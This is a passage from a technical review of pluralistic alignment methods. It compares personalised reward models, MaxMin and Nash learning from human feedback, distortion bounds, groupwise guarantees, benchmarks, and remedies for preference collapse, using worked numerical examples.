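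*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests personalisation methods on data from real users of Amazon, Yelp and Google. Each method had to pick one of 64 candidate texts for a user, and was scored on that text's overlap with a reference text. SynthesizeMe, which gives a language-model judge a written description of the user, achieved only 1 to 2 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice. The same judge did no worse without the description. This is weak evidence against personalisation itself, because a judge that can hardly rank the candidates can make little use of information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models reflect individual preferences, found that leading reward models still have difficulty with this. Ordinary reward models therefore leave room for improvement, but no method has yet been shown to achieve most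 of that improvement reliably on realistic data.

The available labels considerably narrow the choice of model. Whichever model developers pick, they still have to decide how to weigh the groups or users it identifies.

| Labels available | Suitable model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous label per prompt | A single reward, or MixDPO if only strength of preference varies; a mean and spread can flag responses that may be divisive | Cannot separate stable disagreement from random error |
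| Several anonymous labels per prompt | A mean and spread fitted to the shares of votes, with anchor labels from people if spreads must be comparable across prompts | Does not show which users want which response |
| A few labels per user, from many users | A mixture with a small number of groups, a hidden variable with a check for collapse, or shared features with weights pulled towards the average | Depends on asking questions that reveal the relevant differences |
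| Many labels per user | Shared features with a separate weight vector for each user | Misses preferences that the features do not cover |

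## Choosing whose preferences to serve and testing the result

Once developers know what each group wants, they still have to decide what the policy should aim for. They can choose among at least five objectives, and each needs its own test:

- The highest average value. The test is the mean rating that a representative sample of users gives the responses.
- The best outcome for the worst-off group. The test is the lowest of the groups' mean ratings.
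- A policy that no rival beats in pooled comparisons. The test is its win rate against each rival, with everyone's choices counted together.
- A range of responses that matches the population. The test is the distance between how often the model gives each response and how many people favour it.
- A separate policy for each user or group. The test is how each group rates its own policy, compared with the best shared policy for that group.

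### Five policies for one population

Suppose there are three possible responses to the career prompt. A lists practical steps, B suggests time off, and C offers some of each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of users | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value to 40% of users | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mean value | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

If people always choose the response they value more, and there is no KL penalty, the five objectives lead to five different policies.

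| Objective | Best policy | Value to majority | Value to minority | Mean value | Lowest win rate | Distance from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Worst-off group | C five times in six, otherwise B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 40% | 0.83 |
| Unbeaten policy | Always A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Match the population | A 60%, B 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 46% | 0.00 |
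| Separate policies | A to the majority, B to the minority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70% | 0.00 |

The lowest win rate is the policy's win rate against the single response that does best against it, counting a tie as half a win. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the policy gives each response and the share of people who like that response best.

Response C has the highest mean value, but it is nobody's favourite and loses to A by 60 to 40. A policy that always gives C is as far from the population's favourites as a policy can be. A policy that succeeds in maximising mean value can therefore appear to fail when it is tested against a different objective.

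Separate policies do best in every column because they use information about who is asking. They can't help when the model lacks that information, or when many people must share one text, such as a public leaflet. Ordinary training on pooled choices, with a weak enough KL penalty, would also end with A, which has the highest Borda score.

### Serving the worst-off group

The MaxMin objective that Chakraborty and colleagues propose is

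$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. The training loop works as follows:

1. Fit a reward model for each group.
2. Sample responses from the current policy and calculate each group's average reward.
3. Find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty.
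5. Return to step 2, and keep the final policy after a fixed number of rounds.

Each update uses only the reward of the group whose average is currently lower. If the policy starts by mostly giving A, the minority is worse off, so the updates make B and C more likely. Once the minority's average passes the majority's, the updates switch to the majority's reward. With small steps, the policy should settle near the point where the two averages are equal.

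Finding the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't make those rewards comparable. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the loop would always treat the other group as worse off. Measuring each group's gain over the reference model would remove the added constant but not differences in scale, since a group that answers more consistently gets larger reward gaps. One possible convention is to rescale every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, as Poddar and colleagues did for individual users.

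In the film-review experiment, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. MaxMin training produced reviews that were both positive and short, while single-reward training did not. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so one policy could satisfy everyone.

The Tulu 2 experiments used three pairs of groups with opposed preferences, including the elementary-school and PhD groups described earlier, which are the first pair. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and also judged the results on 50 test prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's response above the original Tulu 2 model's, first from the majority's point of view and then from the minority's. The ratios in the table are the mixes of annotators used for single-reward training.

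| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% / 44.0% | 55.6% / 51.7% | 55.6% / 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% / 48.0% | 52.1% / 49.4% | 58.1% / 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

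With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/50}$, or about 7 points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 10 points if they are independent, and perhaps less here because both rates come from the same prompts. MaxMin's training data had equal numbers from each group, so the fairest comparison is with single-reward training at 1:1. In that comparison MaxMin leads by 1 to 8 points, which is weak evidence that it is better.

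The evidence is stronger at 10:1, where MaxMin's lead for the minority is between 10 and 15 points in all three pairs. If the pairs were independent, the average lead of 12 points would be about two standard errors. But the models being compared differ in their mix of training data as well as their training method, so part of the lead may come from the data. Chakraborty and colleagues also compared each model only with the original Tulu 2, so they didn't test MaxMin directly against single-reward training.

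Both groups in the first pair preferred MaxMin's responses to the original model's. Their win rates added up to 117.5 per cent, whereas they would have added up to 100 if the groups had disagreed about every pair of responses. GPT-4's verdicts must therefore partly reflect qualities that both groups liked, so some of the gain may not come from resolving their conflict.

One objection to MaxMin is that a tiny group can determine the policy for everyone. If the minority in the career example were 4 per cent of users instead of 40, always giving A would have a mean value of 0.96, but MaxMin would still choose the policy with a mean value of 0.67. Its defenders can reply that this protects people to whom the answer matters a great deal, such as the students who need to know about the Pell Grant. A developer could also set a minimum group size or limit how much mean value to give up. The result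 would still depend on how the developer divides people into groups, because a finer division can reveal a group that is worse off.

### A policy that no rival beats

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not give each response a score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as a game between two policies. Let $M(a,b)$ be the share of pooled comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$ minus the share it loses, and let both policies stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. NLHF chooses

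$$\pi_N \in \arg\max_{\pi_1}\;\min_{\pi_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_1,\;y_2\sim\pi_2}\big[M(y_1,y_2)\big].$$

The two players have the same options, so the best result either can guarantee is a tie. The chosen policy therefore wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every permitted rival. Without the KL limit, this way of choosing a policy is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Finding the policy for a real language model also takes exploration, which is covered later.

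If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, NLHF always gives that response. When majorities form a cycle, it chooses among several responses at random. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. NLHF gives each response with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so it gives A 27 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent and C 9 per cent.

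NLHF is also less sensitive to which responses annotators compare. In the earlier example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, a majority prefers $x$ to each of the others. Showing $z$ more often or adding copies of $y$ could change which response a single reward model ranked first, but NLHF would always choose $x$.

The drawback of NLHF is that a bare majority can get everything. In the career example, it always gives A, which is worth nothing to 40 per cent of users. NLHF also does not directly account for how much people care, so it chooses A even though the majority would lose only 0.2 by accepting C and the minority would gain 0.6.

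### Distortion

Real annotators sometimes choose the response they value less, and these inconsistent choices contain some information about strength of preference. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1, and chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(\alpha(u(a)-u(b))\big)$. The number $\alpha$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. (They call it $\beta$, the letter used here for the weight on the KL penalty.)

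In the career example with $\alpha = 5$, the majority chooses A over C only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority chooses C over A 95 per cent of the time. C wins 54 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so NLHF selects C. With $\alpha = 10$, the majority chooses A over C 88 per cent of the time, so A wins overall and NLHF selects it.

Distortion measures how much average value a method can lose by learning from comparisons. If $W(\pi)$ is the average value of policy $\pi$ to users, the distortion of a method is

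$$\sup\;\frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\hat\pi)},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons and $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the same KL limit. The supremum covers all populations, reference models and KL limits. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method achieves only half the possible value for some population. In the career example with $\alpha = 10$, the ratio for NLHF is $0.72/0.60$, or 1.2.

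The bound for NLHF has a short proof. Let $\ell = \big(\sigma(\alpha)-\tfrac12\big)/\alpha$. For a gap $d$ between 0 and 1, the curve $\sigma(\alpha d)-\tfrac12$ lies above the straight line $\alpha\ell d$ and below the tangent $\alpha d/4$. It follows that, for any values $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \alpha\big(\tfrac14 u-\ell v\big).$$

Let $u$ be a random user's value for a response from NLHF's policy, and $v$ the same user's value for a response from $\pi^*$. NLHF's policy wins at least half its comparisons with $\pi^*$, so the left side is at least zero on average. The average of the right side is then at least zero too, which gives

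$$\frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi_N)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4\ell} \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\alpha}}{1-e^{-\alpha}}.$$

The bound is 1.08 for $\alpha = 1$, 2.53 for $\alpha = 5$ and 5.00 for $\alpha = 10$.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better bound from one comparison per user. Suppose $\alpha = 5$ and about 2.5 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. Votes then split evenly on every pair, so no method can identify the special response, even though its average value is about 2.5 times that of any other.

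| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | $\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\alpha}}{1-e^{-\alpha}}$ | The same |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large, and at most the square of NLHF's | Can grow exponentially with $\alpha$, or have no bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and the ones the policy can give. The following example, again with $\alpha = 5$, shows how.

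| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean value | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose R appears in the data 150 times as often as P or Q. Almost every comparison of P or Q is then against R, and Q wins 3.6 per cent of these while P wins 3.2 per cent. The reward model therefore gives Q a higher score than P, although P would win 71 per cent of comparisons with Q. If the reference model almost never gives R, the KL limit prevents the policy from giving it often, so the choice is between P and Q. RLHF chooses Q, whose average value is less than a sixth of P's.

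This requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the reference model writes, as they might if a developer reused an old dataset collected from other models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference model itself.

NLHF's better guarantee also applies to the worst case, so NLHF doesn't always produce the higher average. In the $x$, $y$ and $z$ example, NLHF gives $x$, with a mean value of 0.60, while a single reward model fitted to equally frequent pairs favours $y$, with a mean value of 0.94.

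Average value is also open to objection as a goal, because it lets many small gains outweigh a large loss for a few people. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the difference between the best and worst responses matters equally to everyone, and MaxMin has the same problem. The usual defence of averaging is that it takes the strength of preferences into account, which majority rule does not.

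### A separate policy for each group

NLHF's guarantee covers the population's average but not the average within any group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to groups. If groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF on each group's comparisons. But groups can overlap, since the same user may be over 60, have children and work from home. With $K$ overlapping groups there are up to $2^K$ combinations, and most would have very little data.

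Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) keeps one distribution over responses and one weight for each group. Each user receives responses drawn from a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions, and each comparison they make during training updates all of those groups. Given enough comparisons, no fixed distribution within the KL limit can beat the resulting policy by more than a small margin within any group. NLHF's distortion bound then applies to every group separately. The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

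Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as values, simulated one comparison per person in the training data, and scored the result on other people's ratings. One of the six groups was everyone, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF, 1.28 under NLHF and 1.12 when the coffee was chosen at random. NLHF gave the population a higher average value than random choice but made several groups worse off.

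The ratings came from real people, which is rare in tests of these methods. However, choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's responses. The researchers also looked at a reserved part of the data before selecting the groups, because they wanted some whose preferences differed from the average. The results therefore don't show how much a typical group would gain.

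Personalised policies can also misjudge what people want. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that people with the same demographic label often disagree, and that a model may respond to the label with a stereotype. Using a person's own choices reduces this risk but requires more data. Personalisation may also leave people hearing only views they already hold. Developers could instead show several views on contested questions and personalise only matters such as length and tone.

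### The case for social choice

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Ordinary training already combines preferences, but few people examine how. The researchers argue that choosing the method deliberately could be fairer and make people more willing to accept the result. Consulting a more diverse group could also improve accuracy on factual questions, because such a group is less likely to miss something important.

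Social choice theory can also help developers decide who takes part. They could select annotators the way organisers select members of citizens' assemblies, or let the people affected elect representatives. Some of the theory's rules produce a probability distribution instead of a single winner. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that such rules suit controversial questions, because any one answer would leave out considerations on some side of the debate.

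Another option is a multi-winner rule, which chooses a small set of answers that together represent the voters. The model could present these answers as a list. In the career example, a rule with two winners could choose A and B, so everyone would find their favourite in the same response.

One objection is that choosing a voting rule requires the same kind of value judgement that the rule was supposed to settle. By Arrow's theorem, every rule has some unwelcome property, and reasonable people will disagree about which property to accept. The best reply is that nobody can avoid this choice, because fitting a single reward model already amounts to using something close to Borda count.

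Elections have a few candidates, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide what people should vote on. They suggest that people could write their preferred response, which would let them support an answer the model hadn't produced.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers often call a model "pluralistic" if it reflects disagreement between people, but the word has several meanings. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three of them, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

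- *Overton pluralism* means covering the range of views that people support, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and keeping current access.
- *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully following a stated perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as people in a particular population do.

Distributional pluralism is the same as the objective of matching the population, and steerable pluralism is close to having a separate policy for each group. Overton pluralism suggests a different approach, in which a single response can present several views.

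For Overton pluralism, let $O_H$ be the set of views that people support and $O_M$ the set that the model presents. The survey suggests two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

If people support four views and the model presents five, including three of those four, its coverage is 75 per cent (three of four) and its validity is 60 per cent (three of five). A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, but its validity would fall.

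A test of steerability must check whether an instruction brings the model's answers closer to those of the people it describes. Suppose 70 per cent of a group supports a policy, and the model's answers favour it 50 per cent of the time by default and 95 per cent of the time when it is told to answer as a member of that group. The instruction moves the answers in the right direction but widens the gap with the group from 20 points to 25. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing the model on questions where groups agree, since a model that relies on stereotypes may show differences that don't exist.

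A model can pass a distributional test and still be wrong about every group. In an example from the survey, two groups of equal size choose an option 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and the model reverses these figures. Its overall rate of 50 per cent is right, but its rate for each group is off by 60 points. The overall distance can also be small when the model omits a minority view. If people split 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three answers and the model gives them 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time, the distance is only 0.1.

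Testing each group separately exposes such errors but requires enough people in each. With 25 respondents, the standard error of a share near 50 per cent is 10 percentage points. The survey therefore recommends reporting group sizes and uncertainty along with the scores.

The main objection to matching a population is that popular answers aren't always good. If 10 per cent of people believe something false about a medicine, a model that matched the population perfectly would repeat it one time in ten. Matching also had the lowest mean value of the five policies in the career example, because many users received a response meant for somebody else. Matching is easier to defend when the purpose is to estimate public opinion, or when a question has no correct answer. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar distinction between describing what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it.

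The survey sorted published studies by the kind of pluralism they tested and the people they used as a reference. Only 4 of the 38 entries concerned Overton pluralism, and none of these tested whether a model covered the views of a particular country or subgroup. These counts cover only the studies that met the survey's criteria.

### Benchmarks and logged data

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, the model had to use a description of a community to choose which of about four comments the community had voted for most strongly. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

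A second task, predicting how a community's votes divide among the comments, needs more than one measure. DeepSeek-R1's predictions were the closest to the actual distributions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. But it identified the most popular comment less than 10 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. It may have predicted nearly equal shares for every comment, which can give a low divergence even if the predictions reflect nothing about the community.

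When asked which community had produced a set of votes, GPT-4o was right 84 per cent of the time. It was still 92 per cent as accurate when Lin and Wei hid the votes. It apparently relied on the topic or style of the text, so the task mostly didn't measure how well it understood the community's preferences.

Reddit votes are also an imperfect measure of what a community prefers. Reddit shows only the difference between votes for and against a comment, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the two totals. Members who don't vote don't affect the result, and comments that more people see can collect more votes.

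Another approach is to evaluate a new policy on responses that people have already judged. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*, do this with records such as film reviews and the number of readers who found each one helpful. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from responses that a different policy produced. If the new policy would give a response twice as often as the old one did, that response counts double. Simplified to one response per prompt, the estimate is

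$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}\big[\eta_t-\log\pi(a_t\mid x_t)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\eta_t$ is the human rating of response $a_t$. The logarithm rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. Huang and colleagues also use the estimate as a training objective, and report more varied responses with no loss of general ability.

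The method needs no new annotators, but it can't evaluate kinds of response that the records don't contain. It also rewards variety without checking whether anyone wants the additional responses, so a high score doesn't establish Overton pluralism. Helpfulness votes combine the judgements of all readers, so a policy could score well while failing one group completely.

The weights also differ from true probability ratios, because Huang and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens in a response to compare responses of different lengths. If the new policy makes each token in a 50-token response 1.1 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 117 times as likely, but its weight is only 1.1. Averaging keeps the estimate stable, but the result is no longer an estimate of the policy's actual average value.

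### Simulated annotators and model judges

Simulated annotators let researchers test an algorithm against known preferences. In the film-review experiment, for example, Chakraborty and colleagues could compare the results with the exact preferences they had programmed. But they also chose the number and size of the groups and how strongly the groups disagreed, so such experiments can't show whether real populations divide in the same way.

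Giving a model a persona doesn't solve this problem. In a second test of GLHF, Brodkey and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" as 16 different personas. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.07 under GLHF and 1.36 under NLHF. The ratings are the model's predictions of what someone with a certain education or writing preference would like, and they may vary less than the preferences of real people who fit that description.

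Using the same model as annotator and judge creates a further risk. If GPT-4 wrongly rates long answers as better for PhD students, it will do so in both roles, and the win rate will rise even if real PhD students like the answers less.

A different judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Lin and Wei used three models to judge whether responses suited a community and took the majority verdict. When they compared the models with human judges, the models recognised clear preferences well but were less reliable when people were neutral. In a stronger test, members of each community would judge the responses themselves, with enough from each to measure how much they disagree.

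## How optimisation narrows a model's responses, and ways to keep them varied

A policy can almost completely ignore the preferences of 40 per cent of annotators, even when the reward model has learned the exact split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It happens during optimisation, so better reward modelling alone does not prevent it.

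### Preference collapse

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators choose response A over response B. The reward model then learns a gap of $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ between them, and putting that gap into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The policy's odds equal the annotators' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, multiplied by the reference model's odds. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and note that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The power is therefore between 10 and 100.

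Let A be the practical steps from the career prompt and B the advice to take time off. The reference model gives A 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9), and annotators prefer A by 60 to 40 (odds of 1.5). With $\beta = 1$, the policy's odds are $9 \times 1.5 = 13.5$, so it gives A 93 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the annotators' odds are raised to the tenth power, which is about 58, so the policy gives A 99.8 per cent of the time.

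No value of $\beta$ produces a 60–40 policy here, because a very large $\beta$ leaves A at 90 per cent and any smaller value raises that percentage.

The KL penalty is only partly responsible for the collapse that both studies attribute to it. Xiao and colleagues also show that with no penalty, a majority of 51 per cent is enough to make the policy always give the majority's response, so the penalty slows the collapse. The problem is that one number, $\beta$, controls both how sharply the policy favours high rewards and how closely it follows the reference model. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with another $f$-divergence does not remove the reference model's influence.

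The harm from the collapse depends on why annotators disagree. If all of them slightly prefer A and sometimes choose B by mistake, a policy that always gives A suits everyone. Slocum and colleagues mention that HH-RLHF annotators disagreed 37 per cent of the time, perhaps largely through random error. In that case, they say, exaggerating the majority's choice corrects mistakes as a majority vote would. But if 40 per cent of annotators really want the advice about time off, the same exaggeration deprives them of it.

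### What happens in the next round

The narrowed policy also generates the responses that annotators compare next. Suppose they judge one pair of responses for each of 1,000 prompts like this one. About 180 pairs contain one A and one B when the reference model generates both responses, but only about 4 do when the policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ generates them.

This makes an early mistake hard to correct. Suppose the first annotators were unrepresentative, and the developer recruits a second panel in which 70 per cent prefer B. The first round supplied 108 choices of A and 72 of B, and the second adds only about 1 choice of A and 3 of B. A reward model fitted to both rounds still puts A ahead, by 59 to 41, and a policy retrained from the original reference model gives A 99.7 per cent of the time. If the reference model had written the second batch too, the combined labels would have favoured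 B by 55 to 45, and the new policy would have given B about 45 per cent of the time.

Responses narrow faster if the developer uses each round's policy as the next round's reference model. Each round then applies the annotators' preference again, so two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same effect as one at $\beta = 0.05$. With the original 60–40 preference, the policy gives B about once in 30,000 responses after two rounds.

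Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, saw this kind of narrowing when they asked Llama 3.1 8B for the first name, birthplace and job of an imaginary person. The share of values in valid answers that were unique was 20 per cent after offline DPO and 9 per cent after online DPO.

The reward in this experiment depended only on whether an answer was correctly formatted. It didn't favour any name or city, so the closed-form policy would produce the same mix of people in both cases. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from the training process, which the formula leaves out.

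### Wording, content and values

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three properties of a set of responses, and a method can increase one without touching the others.

| What varies | Example for the career prompt | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Two responses recommend the same course in different words | Share of word sequences that are distinct; overlap of word sequences between responses (self-BLEU) |
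| Content | One response recommends a course and the other a new project | Distance between the responses' embeddings; a language model's rating of how much the ideas differ |
| Values | One response assumes that the career should continue and the other questions it | A language model's rating of each response's stance |

Preference collapse matters to minorities mostly because of what the last row of the table describes, but the first two rows are easier to measure. The measures also have faults. Embedding distance, for example, can count nonsense as diversity. When Slocum and colleagues raised the sampling temperature until the text began to break down, the distance between embeddings kept growing, but a language-model judge rated the content of the most garbled responses as less varied.

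Measures of stance can also mislead by rating a model as more diverse when its answers are more evenly split than people's views. Slocum and colleagues had models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 1 (strongly disagrees) to 4 (strongly agrees), and they used the standard deviation of the scores to measure diversity. Suppose 90 per cent of people strongly agree with a statement and the rest strongly disagree. A model that matched them would have a standard deviation of 0.9, while one that split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement would have a standard deviation of 1.5.

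### Changing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's probabilities exactly, a property they call preference matching. For a list of possible responses, the target is $\pi_i = e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$. If A and B are the only responses, their target probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, whatever probabilities the reference model gives them.

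To find the penalty, let $R(\pi_i)$ be an unknown term added to the reward of response $i$. Maximising $\sum_i \pi_i\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)$, with the probabilities summing to 1, requires

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}.$$

At the target, $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. The derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$ must therefore be $-\log\pi$ plus a constant, and integrating gives

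$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The last two terms add only a constant when averaged over the policy's responses, so they don't affect the result. The remaining term averages to the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across responses. The matching objective is therefore the average reward plus exactly 1 times the entropy, with no reference model.

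Dropping the reference model can make a model produce mostly nonsense, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. Suppose a million nonsensical responses each have a reward 10 points below A's. Each is only $e^{-10}$ times as likely as A, but together they are about 45 times as likely as A. Xiao and colleagues had this problem with OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was about 7 after ordinary RLHF and 2,344 after preference matching.

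Their remedy, conditional preference matching, applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest. This excludes most nonsense, but it can also exclude minority views that the reference model seldom expresses, so the method helps those views least. In the career example, both responses qualify at a threshold of 5 per cent, and the policy splits 60–40 between them. At 30 per cent only A qualifies, and the policy gives it 94 per cent, slightly more than with the ordinary penalty at $\beta = 1$.

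Xiao and colleagues tested the conditional version on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, with $\beta = 1$ and a threshold of 0.3. A complete response almost never has a probability as high as 0.3, so the threshold presumably applied to individual tokens, a case the theorem does not cover. For pairs of sampled responses, the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which they describe as better alignment with human preferences. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Entropy, their own measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

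The divergence is hard to interpret because it compares exact texts. Suppose a model answers "Yes" half the time, and otherwise writes one of a billion equally likely paragraphs that mean no. Users see the two opinions equally often, but the divergence compares a probability of one half with one in two billion. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain why the reference model's relative probabilities were so often close to 0 or 1.

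Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate the two jobs that $\beta$ does. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy minus an entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses, which is large when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}e^{r/\alpha}$. The corresponding DPO loss is

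$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ recovers ordinary DPO. The table compares the policies for the career example.

| Policy | Gives A | Gives B | Pairs with both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 180 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 93% | 7% | 128 |
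| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 96% | 4% | 81 |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ | 65% | 35% | 454 |
| Preference matching | 60% | 40% | 480 |

Even doubling $\alpha$ makes about twenty times as many pairs informative about the choice between A and B. But raising it to $\alpha = 1$ weakens the reference model's protection against nonsense. If two responses have equal rewards and the reference model gives one a millionth as often as the other, ordinary training preserves that ratio. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the unlikely response becomes a quarter as common as the other. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best.

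In theory, the method is the same as raising the temperature of a DPO policy for whole responses at once. Ordinary temperature changes the probabilities of each token separately, which can change how complete responses rank, so that the best one is no longer the most likely. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF and compared 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature for all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures. It gave a better trade-off for six of the nine when DPO also used sampling rules that discard the least likely tokens.

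They also gave models up to 128 attempts at school mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On hard problems, the share solved rose from 49 per cent with DPO to 58 per cent with $\alpha$ 10 per cent above $\beta$. DPO at a slightly higher temperature reached 54 per cent. On problems of medium difficulty, however, the chance of a correct answer at the first attempt fell from 9 to 6 per cent. More variety was therefore useful for hard problems when the model could try many times and someone could check the answers, but it reduced accuracy when only one answer counted.

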